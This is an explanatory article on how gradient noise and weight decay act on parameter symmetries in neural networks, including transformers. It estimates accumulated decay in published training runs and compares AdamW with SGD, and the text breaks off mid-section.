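# How strongly gradient noise and weight decay simplify neural networks in large-scale training

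## Symmetries in network weights and the two forces that act on them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same function. Two ordinary parts of training, gradient noise and weight decay, move a network from one such setting to another, and under some conditions they move it to settings where part of the network no longer affects the output. Some theorists think this is one reason trained networks are less complex than their size would allow. The mechanism follows from fairly simple mathematics, but it is harder to determine how much of this simplification happens in a training run of realistic length.

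Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the data. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on a small random sample, called a batch. Gradient noise is the random difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the data.

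Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step. In AdamW, the optimizer behind most large language models, this proportion is η times the decay strength λ. Unlike SGD, AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as much as weights with large ones.

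### A network with two weights

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common network components. A simple example is a network with two weights, u and w, that computes f(x) = uwx. It has a rescaling symmetry, because multiplying u by any positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For instance, setting (u, w) to (4, 1), (2, 2) or (8, 0.5) gives f(x) = 4x each time.

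Exact gradient descent, with infinitely small steps and no noise, cannot move the network freely among these settings. The loss depends on u and w only through their product. Write G for the slope of the loss with respect to that product. By the chain rule the slope with respect to u is wG and the slope with respect to w is uG, so

du/dt = −wG and dw/dt = −uG.

It follows that u² and w² both change at the rate −2uwG, so their difference u² − w², called the imbalance, stays constant whatever the data. A network that starts with an imbalance of 15 ends with an imbalance of 15, even if the product uw changes.

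Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, showed that this is one case of a general rule. The gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of a continuous symmetry, because the loss does not change along that direction. For a rescaling symmetry between two sets of weights, the rule implies that the difference between their squared norms (the sum of the squared weights in each set) is conserved.

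Weight decay breaks the conservation. Suppose u = 4 and w = 1, the loss is lowest when their product is 4, and decay halves both weights. The imbalance, u² − w², falls from 15 to 3.75, although the ratio of the weights is still 4 to 1. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, makes the same point for matrices: decay alone shrinks the difference of the squared norms but doesn't change their ratio. Decay has also reduced the product to 1. Gradient descent brings it back to 4 while keeping the imbalance at 3.75, which leaves the weights at about 2.51 and 1.59. In a real run, decay and gradient descent act together in tiny steps. This shrinking of the imbalance during training is called balancing, and in this example the function is the same at the end as at the start.

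Gradient noise has a similar effect for a less obvious reason. The gradient on each batch is also perpendicular to the symmetry direction, so noise does not push along it directly. But real steps are finite and straight, while the curve of equivalent settings bends. Working out one step of size η gives

new imbalance = old imbalance × (1 − η²G²).

On the full data, G reaches zero at the best fit and the imbalance u² − w² stops shrinking. On a batch, G keeps fluctuating around zero and its square stays positive, so the imbalance keeps shrinking after the loss has stopped improving. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran this model with the loss (uwx − y)². The imbalance stayed constant without noise and decayed to zero under SGD. It grew without limit when they replaced the batch noise with artificial noise of equal strength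 in all directions, so the decay depends on the particular shape of batch noise.

The result is looser when each side has many weights. One SGD step changes the imbalance by η² times the difference between the two squared gradient norms. The larger set of weights usually has the smaller gradients, since multiplying a matrix by c divides its gradient by c, so the imbalance tends to fall, though it need not reach zero. In a two-layer network that Ziyin and colleagues trained, the gradient noise in the two layers became equal, but the norms became only roughly equal. Kunin and colleagues tested formulas of this kind on VGG-16, an image classifier, over 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet data, and the predictions closely matched the measured norms. The difference between layers fell exponentially toward zero with strong decay but followed no simple pattern with weak decay.

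AdamW does not fit this picture neatly because its rescaled gradients are no longer perpendicular to the symmetry direction. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) looked for conserved quantities in a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They found none for two-layer linear networks and attention layers, apart from |u| − |w| in the two-weight case. Under AdamW, then, the imbalance can drift in either direction even without noise or decay, so arguments that apply SGD theory directly to language models need caution.

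### States that SGD cannot leave

Besides rescaling, which is continuous, networks can have two discrete symmetries. Permutation symmetry means that exchanging two neurons in the same layer, together with all their weights, does not change the network's output. Sign-flip symmetry means that if a neuron's activation function is odd, as the hyperbolic tangent is, flipping the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change the output either.

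Each of these creates a trap, a set of weight values that SGD cannot leave. For example, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights u adds uσ(w·x) to the next layer. Suppose w and u are both zero, and the activation function σ gives zero for zero input, as most modern ones do. The gradient for u is proportional to σ(w·x) and the gradient for w is proportional to u, so both gradients are zero. This holds for every input, and therefore for every batch. Weight decay also leaves zero weights at zero, so SGD cannot bring the neuron back. Both sets of weights have to be zero for this to happen. If only the outgoing weights are zero, σ(w·x) still gives them a gradient and the neuron recovers.

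Two neurons in a layer are also stuck if they have the same incoming and the same outgoing weights. They produce the same activations and receive the same gradients on every batch, so they take the same step and remain identical. The layer then works as if it had one neuron fewer.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call such regions invariant sets because SGD that starts inside one stays inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or sequence of batches. They trace these sets to the network's symmetries. A sign flip or an exchange of neurons acts like a reflection, and the invariant set is the mirror. The loss is the same on both sides, so the gradient at the mirror has no component pointing away from it. For activation functions that are not odd, such as ReLU, the sign-flip symmetry is only approximate, but it is close enough near zero for the argument to hold.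 A single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 invariant sets in which one neuron is lost and about 8.4 million in which a pair merges.

Training does not necessarily reach an invariant set. Weights outside the set may drift toward it or away from it, depending on whether the shape of the loss or the gradient noise has the stronger effect.

### Balancing and collapse

Collapse is the movement of weights to a point where a neuron vanishes, two neurons become identical, or a matrix loses rank. Theoretical work often treats collapse and balancing together because the same forces drive both, but their effects are very different. In the two-weight network, going from (4, 1) to (2, 2) is balancing and the network still computes 4x, while going to (0, 0) is collapse and the network outputs zero for every input.

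Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, edited the weights of a frozen language model. Shifting scale between paired matrices left the output unchanged. Flattening the channels' gain (how strongly each channel counts relative to the others) raised the loss, even though the edit preserved the matrices' norms. Kim took a half-trained language model of 124 million parameters, unbalanced its paired matrices without altering its function, and resumed training. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 points higher than in an unedited run. Periodic rebalancing removed almost all of the damage. Balance can therefore affect how well later training goes, but balanced layers in a trained network are not evidence that the network computes something simpler.

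### Measures of rank

Collapse in a matrix shows up in its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In trained networks hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so researchers use counts that discount small values.

A 4 × 4 matrix with singular values 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 10, has rank 4 but acts mostly along two directions. The table gives three measures for this matrix. Its last column gives baseline values for a large n × n matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers. Many weight matrices are close to this before training.

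| Measure | Definition | Example | Random n × n matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-rank | Fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum | 0.75 (three of four) | about 0.77 |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum | 2.54 | about 0.81n |
| Stable rank | Sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square | 45.82 / 36 = 1.27 | about 0.25n |

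If all four singular values were equal, the measures would be 1, 4 and 4. The three can conflict sharply. Stable rank depends almost entirely on the largest singular value, so one strong direction can push it near 1 while hundreds of weaker directions still carry information. The baseline also matters, since a pseudo-rank of 0.77 in a trained square matrix would show no reduction.

### The symmetries of a transformer

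The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, several heads work in parallel. Each head uses a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K to score how relevant one token is to another, and a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O to determine what passes between them. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately through a wide set of hidden channels. Most current models use a gated version called SwiGLU, in which a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix each produce a number for every channel. The layer applies an activation function to the gate's number and multiplies the result by the up matrix's number. A "down" matrix then maps the products back to a vector of the original size.

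In a head without position information, the score depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Any product ABᵀ stays the same if A is multiplied on the right by an invertible matrix S and B by the transposed inverse of S. This symmetry is much larger than a single rescaling, and the imbalance becomes a matrix, AᵀA − BᵀB. Marcotte and colleagues proved that for a single attention head, exact gradient descent conserves this matrix for the query-key pair and for the value-output pair, and conserves no other independent quantity.

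In the table below, d is the dimension of a head.

| Weights | Change that leaves the output the same | Free directions | Conserved by exact gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and output, per head | Any invertible S | d² | W_VᵀW_V − W_OᵀW_O |
| Query and key, per head, no rotary embedding | Any invertible S | d² | W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K |
| Query and key, with rotary embedding | One scaling and one rotation per pair of coordinates | d | One difference of squared norms per pair |
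| Query and key, with rotary embedding and per-head normalization | Scaling of each matrix by itself | 2, besides those among the learned gains | Squared norm of each matrix |
| Up and down, gated feed-forward | One rescaling per hidden channel | Number of channels | One difference of squared norms per channel |
| Weights directly followed by normalization | Scaling of the weights by themselves | 1 per normalized unit | Squared norm of those weights |

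Attention heads and hidden channels also have permutation symmetries. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) explains that the gate, up and down weights in a gated layer have to be permuted together.

The free directions are a small share of the weights. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that, for attention without rotary embeddings, this share is 1/(2H) in a layer with H heads, or about 1.6% with 32 heads.

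Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) cut the query-key share much further. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R reflects the distance between the two tokens. For S to cancel, it must now commute with R at every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that only matrices that rotate and scale each pair separately do so. Older sinusoidal embeddings, which a model adds to its input, leave the full symmetry in place. In a head of dimension 128, RoPE reduces the free directions from 16,384 to 128. Half of those are rotations, which do not change any norm, so weight decay does not act on them. That leaves 64 conserved differences, compared with 8,256 independent entries in the imbalance matrix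 without RoPE. The value-output pair is unaffected.

Many models share keys and values among groups of query heads. Kim notes that the symmetries still hold in these models, but a single factor applies to the whole group.

Query-key normalization gives W_Q and W_K separate scale symmetries by dividing each query and each key by its own root-mean-square size before computing the score. According to *SwiftQK* (2026), the vision model ViT-22B adopted it to stabilize attention, and several recent series of open language models use it. The usual formula, which *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives, also multiplies the result by learned gains, one per coordinate. It follows from this formula that doubling W_Q leaves the normalized query unchanged, because the query and its size both double. W_K need not shrink to compensate, so the norms of the two matrices are no longer linked. The rotations remain symmetries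 only where the two gains in a pair are equal, and the old trade-off in scale remains only between the query gains and the key gains. In practice, the scale symmetries of W_Q and W_K are very slightly inexact because the formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.

A scale symmetry also reverses the effect of gradient noise, which now pushes the weights away from zero. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras every SGD step increases their norm. Weight decay reduces the norm, and Kunin and colleagues describe it settling where the two effects cancel. Shrinking these weights would not simplify the function anyway.

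In the gated feed-forward layer, each channel has its own rescaling symmetry. The output is linear in the up matrix, so multiplying a channel's up weights by any nonzero number and dividing its down weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The number can be negative, so flipping the signs of both sets of weights is also an exact symmetry. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way because the gate's activation function does not scale in proportion to its input. Rotations that mix channels are not symmetries either, because the layer multiplies gate and up values one channel at a time. Plain feed-forward layers with ReLU have an exact rescaling symmetry, but as Kim points out, those with GELU, which are common in older models, do not.

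### Rate and run length

Most of the theory describes where training ends up if it continues forever. In that limit, the strength of the forces hardly matters. Ziyin and colleagues stress that any gradient noise, however small, eventually makes SGD differ greatly from noiseless descent. But a real run stops after a fixed number of steps, so the strength of the forces can matter.

Suppose a force shrinks some quantity, such as an imbalance or the weights of a dying neuron, by a small fraction r at each step. After T steps, about e^(−rT) of it remains. If rT is 0.1, 90% remains and the force has had little effect. If rT is 1, 37% remains, and if it is 3, 5% remains. A theorem about a symmetry can therefore describe one training run well and be irrelevant to another, because the force can shape the solution only if rT is large enough.

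## How fast weight decay acts compared with the length of a training run

For weight decay, the rate r is ηλ, since each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient loses one part in 10,000 per step and takes 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting size.

The learning rate usually changes during a run. It rises over a short warmup and then falls, and the decay per step rises and falls with it. The total effect therefore depends on a sum over all the steps:

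K = λ × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T).

K is the accumulated decay of the run, and a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to e^(−K) of its starting size. K for a published run can be estimated as the product of the peak learning rate, λ, the number of steps, and the average height of the schedule relative to its peak. That average is one half for a linear warmup followed by a linear fall to zero. If warmup takes 10% of the steps in such a schedule, about 72% of K has accumulated by the halfway point.

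K can be very small in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, usually with a low learning rate. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps with η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1 has a K of 0.01. A weight that receives no gradient keeps 99% of its size over such a run, so decay contributes almost nothing to how the network changes.

Under plain gradient descent the imbalance shrinks twice as fast as a single weight, because it consists of squared weights. Adding decay to the one-step formula for the imbalance gives

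new imbalance = (1 − ηλ)² × old imbalance + η² × (difference of the squared gradient norms).

The starting imbalance therefore shrinks to e^(−2K) of its original value. The last term, which gradient noise keeps from vanishing, adds or removes imbalance during training. Strong decay removes almost all of the starting imbalance, but the total imbalance reaches zero only if the last term also becomes small.

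### Measurements on VGG-16

Kunin and colleagues tested this arithmetic on a quantity that receives no gradient. The last layer of their VGG-16 produces 200 scores, one for each image class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gradients of the 200 weights that leave any one neuron always sum to zero, and only decay can change the sum of those weights. These sums fell along the predicted exponential curves, and faster when λ was larger.

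The learning rate was 0.1 throughout, with no warmup. At the weakest decay, λ = 10⁻⁴, a weight that receives no gradient takes 1/(ηλ) = 100,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its starting size. The run lasted only about 39,000 steps (100 passes through 100,000 images in batches of 256), which gives a K of 0.39. Over that many steps, a weight that receives no gradient keeps 68% of its size, and decay leaves 46% of the starting imbalance.

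Stronger decay removes almost all of the starting imbalance. With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, K is 1.95 and 2% remains. With λ = 10⁻³, K is 3.9 and 0.04% remains. This fits the earlier observation that the difference between layers fell cleanly toward zero only under strong decay. When nearly half of the starting imbalance remains at the end of training, the gradient term can strongly affect the shape of the curve. The team also trained networks at a learning rate of 0.01, where every K is ten times smaller and even the strongest decay gives a K of only 0.39.

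SGD with momentum β updates weights using a running sum of past gradients, and standard implementations include the decay term in that sum. This speeds up the decay by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is ten for the common choice β = 0.9. The momentum runs used a batch size of 128, which doubles the number of steps. With the same learning rate of 0.1 and λ of 10⁻⁴, K is then 7.8 instead of 0.39, and a weight that receives no gradient ends at 0.04% of its starting size instead of 68%. With β = 0.99 and strong decay, the sums overshot zero and oscillated, as the theory predicted. AdamW applies its decay outside the running averages, so momentum does not increase K.

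### The best amount of decay for a language model

Developers choose λ, so they partly control K. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured which choice gives the lowest loss. They trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a public text dataset, using 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The learning rate rose over the first 10% of each run and then fell linearly to zero. For most combinations of model size and data size, they varied λ and the batch size.

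They state the result in terms of the AdamW timescale τ. This is 1/(ηλ) at the peak learning rate, divided by the number of steps in the run. A τ of 0.2 means that decay at full strength would take a fifth of the run to shrink an idle weight to 37%. The best value follows a power law:

τ = 1.084 × (tokens per parameter)^(−0.527).

The best τ is about 1.0 at 1 token per parameter and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the tokens-per-parameter ratio. The fit is close (R² = 0.975). Four larger runs left out of the fit also matched it, including one that used about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest model at 20 tokens per parameter.

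With this schedule, K equals 1/(2τ), so the law also gives the amount of decay that minimizes the loss. The value at 1 token per parameter is outside the range of the experiments.

| Tokens per parameter | Best τ | K | Left of a weight without gradient | Left of the starting imbalance, from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 11% | 1% |
| 80 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.01% |
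| 200 | 0.066 | 7.5 | 0.05% | less than 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 18 | about 2 parts in 100 million | none in practice |

One of the tuned models had 610 million parameters and trained on 12.1 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The peak learning rate was about 0.0020, λ was 0.1, and each batch held about 516,000 tokens, which gives roughly 23,400 steps. These settings give a τ of 0.21 and a K of 2.4, so decay alone leaves about 1% of the starting imbalance. Even a compute-optimal run is therefore long enough for decay to erase most of the imbalance it acts on. Many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to use, and the best K for those runs is even larger.

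The law describes the best setting, but many developers do not tune λ. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) lists GPT-3, LLaMA, Llama 2 and the vision transformer ViT as models whose developers report a λ of 0.1. λ alone does not determine K, which also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Bergsma and colleagues trained the same 610-million-parameter model on the same amount of text with many batch sizes. The table shows how K changed when λ stayed at 0.1.

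| Sequences per batch | Steps | K with λ = 0.1 | Loss with λ = 0.1 | Loss with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 93,800 | 9.5 | 2.595 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 23,400 | 2.4 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 5,860 | 0.59 | 2.599 | 2.592 |
| 8,064 | 733 | 0.07 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

K varies by a factor of 128 across these runs, although λ, the peak learning rate and the amount of text are the same. Decay removes essentially all of the starting imbalance in the run with the smallest batches, but only 14% in the run with the largest. Keeping τ at its best value requires raising λ in proportion to the batch size, and the experiments confirmed this up to the point where larger batches stop being efficient.

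The losses in the last two columns differ by at most 0.032. Most of the extra loss at the largest batch size comes from taking too few steps, and a better λ recovers only a small part of it. A developer can therefore miss the best K by a wide margin with little increase in loss, so the law is a poor guide to the K of any particular model. Finding that K requires the settings of the run.

The best K may also differ between parts of a model. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter language model with separate values of λ for the attention and feed-forward weights. It predicted text best with λ = 0.1 for the attention weights (K = 5.6) and λ = 0.25, the strongest decay they tried, for the feed-forward weights (K = 14). At this model's 80 tokens per parameter, the law gives a single K of 4.6 for all weights.

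An earlier paper by Wang and Aitchison (2024), *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, suggested a different rule. They trained image classifiers for 100 passes through subsets of ImageNet that differed sixteenfold in size. The best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant. Because the number of passes was fixed, the best K also stayed roughly constant, whereas under the law for language models it grows with the amount of data.

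They found the same pattern in a 124-million-parameter language model trained for about four passes on a quarter, half or all of the OpenWebText collection. This result is weak evidence against the law, which predicts that a fourfold increase in data changes the best τ by a factor of about two. They varied λ by factors of two, so that change is only one step of their grid. The image experiments are harder to reconcile with the law, because it predicts a change of more than fourfold there. Repeated data, or image data, may behave differently from text that a model sees once.

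### Accumulated decay in documented runs

The next table shows K for runs whose published settings are complete enough to calculate it, and for the fine-tuning example above. The 610-million-parameter model with 82 tokens per parameter comes from *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025), which studies how much a model retains from each part of its training.

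| Run | Schedule | Peak η | λ | Steps | K | Left of a weight without gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, weakest decay (Kunin and colleagues) | constant | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 39,000 | 0.39 | 68% |
| VGG-16, strongest decay (Kunin and colleagues) | constant | 0.1 | 0.001 | 39,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 610M language model, 20 tokens per parameter (Bergsma and colleagues) | linear to zero | 0.0020 | 0.1 | 23,400 | 2.4 | 9% |
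| 610M language model, 82 tokens per parameter (Bergsma and colleagues) | linear to zero | 0.0020 | 0.1 | 48,400 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 125M language model, 80 tokens per parameter (Kobayashi and colleagues) | cosine to 10% of peak | 0.001 | 0.1 | 103,000 | 5.6 | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning example | constant | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

In the three language models, an idle weight kept little or none of its starting value by the end of training. But these are small research models, and the table doesn't establish whether the same is true of the largest commercial models, which use much bigger batches and lower learning rates. Both reduce K, while longer training raises it.

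The shape of the schedule matters less. The retention study trained its 610-million-parameter model with three schedules. K was 4.9 when the learning rate fell linearly to zero, 5.3 when it fell linearly to a tenth of its peak, and 6.4 when it stayed at its peak until 70% of the way through the run and then dropped to a hundredth of the peak.

Weight decay does very little in the final steps of a run. According to the same study, Meta finished training Llama 3 405B with about three steps in which the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. With a λ of 0.1, decay over those steps would shrink a weight by less than one part in a million.

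If decay erases old weight values, it should also erase the effects of early training. The retention study tested this by measuring the loss of trained models, with up to 3.9 billion parameters, on their own training data in the original order. The loss was lower on batches from later in training than on early ones, which the models predicted about as well as unseen text. Changing η, λ or the batch size had the same effect on the curve of loss against training order whenever it changed τ by the same amount. Models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters also had curves of matching shape when τ matched.

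These curves support τ as the right measure of how λ affects retention, but they don't show that decay alone causes forgetting. As λ approaches zero, the curve approaches a shape that depends on the learning rate schedule and is not flat. Early batches also lose influence faster than decay predicts, so the formula fitted to the curves needs an extra factor for position in the run. The study attributes this factor to changes in the loss surface, since an update that helped early in training may no longer help once the other weights have moved.

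### Which weights survive under AdamW

K describes a weight that receives no gradient, but few weights are in that position. For all the others, the outcome depends on how the optimizer weighs the gradient against the decay. An AdamW step is

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × m/√v,

where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Wang and Aitchison pointed out that this makes the weight itself a moving average. It averages the past values of −m/√v, divided by λ, over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. The starting value enters this average with the share e^(−K).

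The formula shows where a weight settles if its gradient keeps the same statistics. Decay removes ηλ|w| per step. The gradient adds, on average, η times the ratio of the mean gradient to its root-mean-square size. The two cancel when

|w| = (1/λ) × |mean gradient| / root-mean-square gradient.

If λ is 0.1 and the mean gradient is only 1% of the root-mean-square gradient, the weight still settles at 0.1, even though nearly all of the gradient is noise. That is five times the typical starting size of most weights in the 125-million-parameter model of Kobayashi and colleagues, which was 0.02. A mean gradient of 0.2% of the root-mean-square is enough to keep a weight at that starting size. The mean gradient cannot exceed the root-mean-square gradient, so no weight can settle above 1/λ, which is 10 here. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same limit for AdamW runs that converge.

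This formula does not depend on the absolute size of the gradient. Under plain SGD, a weight settles at the mean gradient divided by λ. If the mean gradient is 10⁻⁶, its root-mean-square size is 10⁻⁴, and λ is 0.1, the weight settles at 10⁻⁵ under SGD and at 0.1 under AdamW. Parts of a network that contribute only slightly to the loss are therefore much less vulnerable to decay under AdamW than SGD theory suggests.

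Noise alone also keeps weights away from zero. If a weight's gradient is purely random from batch to batch, each step moves the weight by about η in a random direction while decay pulls it back. Its typical size settles near √(η/(2λ)), which is 0.07 for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. A useless weight of this kind ends up larger than it started. With these values, a steady component of the gradient shifts the weight by more than this typical size once the component exceeds about 0.7% of the root-mean-square gradient.

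Some weights receive a gradient only occasionally. For example, the input vector for a rare word receives one only when that word occurs. With the averaging constants that Kobayashi and Bergsma both used (0.9 for m and 0.95 for v), one isolated gradient after a long quiet period moves the weight by a total of about 5.8η, almost regardless of the gradient's size. If such a gradient arrives once in 1,000 steps and always has the same sign, the weight settles near 0.06 when λ is 0.1. If it arrives once in 10,000 steps, the weight settles near 0.006, and if once in 100,000, near 0.0006, which is about 3% of a starting size of 0.02.

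All of these estimates treat the gradient as independent of the weights, but during training it changes as the weights change. Bergsma and colleagues note this limitation in *Power Lines*, though they still find the moving average useful for prediction. Once a weight has served its purpose in reducing the loss, its mean gradient usually falls. The weight then settles where the remaining mean gradient balances the decay. For a weight of 0.1, a mean gradient of 1% of the root-mean-square gradient is enough. Decay at the usual strength removes weights that have no effect on the loss, but a small, consistent effect is enough to preserve a weight. This distinction matters for what happens to circuits that a network no longer needs.

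### Weights followed by normalization

When normalization directly follows a layer's weights, SGD steps lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. Kunin and colleagues show that the two effects cancel when the squared norm of the weights equals η/(2λ) times the squared gradient norm, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. From then on, each step rotates the weight vector by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, that is about a quarter of a degree per step, regardless of the data.

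These weights approach equilibrium faster than K alone suggests. Doubling the norm halves the gradient, and if nothing else about the gradient changes, the gap between the fourth power of the norm and its final value shrinks to e^(−4K) of its initial size. In the VGG-16 run with a K of 0.39, about a fifth of the gap remains. In a VGG-16 with batch normalization, the measured norms rose steadily when λ was zero, as the theory predicts, and followed more complicated curves when λ was nonzero.

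Wang and Aitchison proved that if the overall scale of a network's weights has no effect on its output, some changes to AdamW's settings cancel out. Multiplying the learning rate η and the starting weights by the same number, dividing λ by it, and adjusting AdamW's small stabilizing constant to match gives a network that computes the same function at every step as the original would have. The learning rate, λ and the starting scale therefore affect the function only through ηλ and the size of the first step relative to the starting weights. In such a network, λ controls how quickly the weights change direction.

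Wang and Aitchison exempt normalization layers from decay, as do the two Bergsma studies, so K is zero for the gains in those layers. With this exemption, decay would not balance the query gains against the key gains in a model with query-key normalization.

### Balance under AdamW

Under SGD, weight decay drives two matrices A and B that enter the network only through their product ABᵀ toward AᵀA = BᵀB. At a stationary point, the gradient on each matrix must cancel the decay. If G is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the product, this means λA = GB and λB = GᵀA, where λ is the decay strength. Kobayashi and colleagues multiply the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ. The right-hand sides are then transposes of each other, and the left-hand sides are symmetric, so the imbalance AᵀA − BᵀB is exactly zero. They also prove that under exact gradient descent every entry of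 the imbalance matrix shrinks exponentially during training.

This argument fails under AdamW, which rescales the gradients. Suppose all gradients in A have root-mean-square size a, and all those in B have size b. The same algebra then gives a × AᵀA = b × BᵀB. If the gradients in A are twice as large, the squared norm of B is twice that of A at convergence, and further decay will not remove the difference. In a real model the sizes vary from weight to weight, so no simple relation holds. Decay still erases the starting values, but the matrices can settle into a new imbalance that the gradients maintain.

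Even where AdamW leads to balance, it can take longer than SGD. In the two-weight network, the gradient steps of a simplified Adam preserve u − w, and decay shrinks that difference to e^(−K) of its starting value. If the weights start at (4, 1), K is 2.4, and the gradient holds their product at 4, they end at about 2.14 and 1.87. The imbalance, u² − w², falls from 15 to 1.1, which is 7% of its starting value, compared with less than 1% under SGD.

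Kobayashi and colleagues' proof covers a simplified optimizer with momentum, noise and separate weight decay. It leaves out the division by gradient size, so it does not apply to AdamW, though their experiments use AdamW. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to recall which of 20 tokens had been paired with a given token, varying the weight decay λ in the attention layers and keeping it at 0.1 elsewhere. The imbalance between the value and output matrices fell toward zero whenever λ was positive, and faster when λ was larger. At least on this small task, AdamW with weight decay came close to the balance that SGD theory predicts.

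They then looked for the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, Meta's pretrained language model. For the first head in each layer, they compared the squared norm of each row of the query matrix with that of the matching row of the key matrix. Most pairs were nearly equal, and so were the corresponding norms in the value and output matrices. They also compared the average of the two matrices' squared norms with the sum of the singular values of their product. These two quantities are equal when the matrices are perfectly balanced, and they agreed almost perfectly across all heads and layers. A pretrained vision transformer gave similar results. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that decay had acted on these models long enough to balance them, which matters for their argument about rank.

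The inference is weak for queries and keys because their matrices may have been balanced from the start. Developers commonly draw both from the same random distribution. The squared norm of a row of 4,096 such weights varies by only about 2%, so the rows would nearly match before training. The comparison with singular values has the same problem, because the two quantities already agree to within about 1% for two random matrices with 128 rows of 4,096 weights each. Exact gradient descent would preserve this balance without weight decay. AdamW would not necessarily preserve it, but queries and keys receive the same inputs and play similar roles, so their norms could grow together. Kobayashi and colleagues do not report the starting norms of Llama 2.

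The value and output matrices could provide better evidence, since some recipes start them at different scales. In the 125-million-parameter model, the matrices that feed into a skip connection, including the output matrix, started at about a seventh of the usual scale, so the squared norms of a value-output pair initially differed by a factor of about 48. Equal norms after training would be evidence in that case, because training must have removed the difference. The matching norms in Llama 2 may be weaker evidence, depending on how its developers initialized these matrices.

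## How fast gradient noise balances layers

Developers set the speed of weight decay directly by choosing η and λ. The speed at which gradient noise balances two layers also depends on the batch size and on how much the gradient varies across training examples. That variation differs between networks, so researchers have to measure it.

### One step of SGD

In the two-weight network, write g for the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. One SGD step gives

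new u = u − ηwg and new w = w − ηug.

Squaring each expression produces the same cross term, −2ηuwg, so the cross terms cancel in the difference:

new u² − new w² = (u² − w²)(1 − η²g²).

This holds exactly for any batch and any step size. The average of g² is the square of the slope on the full data plus the variance from sampling. If C₀ is the variance of the slope across single examples, the slope on a batch of S independent examples has variance C₀/S. Near a minimum the full-data slope is zero, so the imbalance shrinks on average by the fraction η²C₀/S per step. It takes about S/(η²C₀) steps to fall to 37% of its starting value.

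Earlier in training, the full-data slope G is not zero, but it usually does little to shrink the imbalance. A small step of full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss by about ηG²(u² + w²). The sum of η²G² over a run is therefore about η times the total fall in the loss, divided by u² + w². If the loss falls by 2, η is 0.1 and u² + w² stays near 5, the sum is 0.04, and the imbalance shrinks by about 4%.

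### Noise compared with decay

Weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of the imbalance per step, so near a minimum the two effects together shrink it at the rate

η²C₀/S + 2ηλ.

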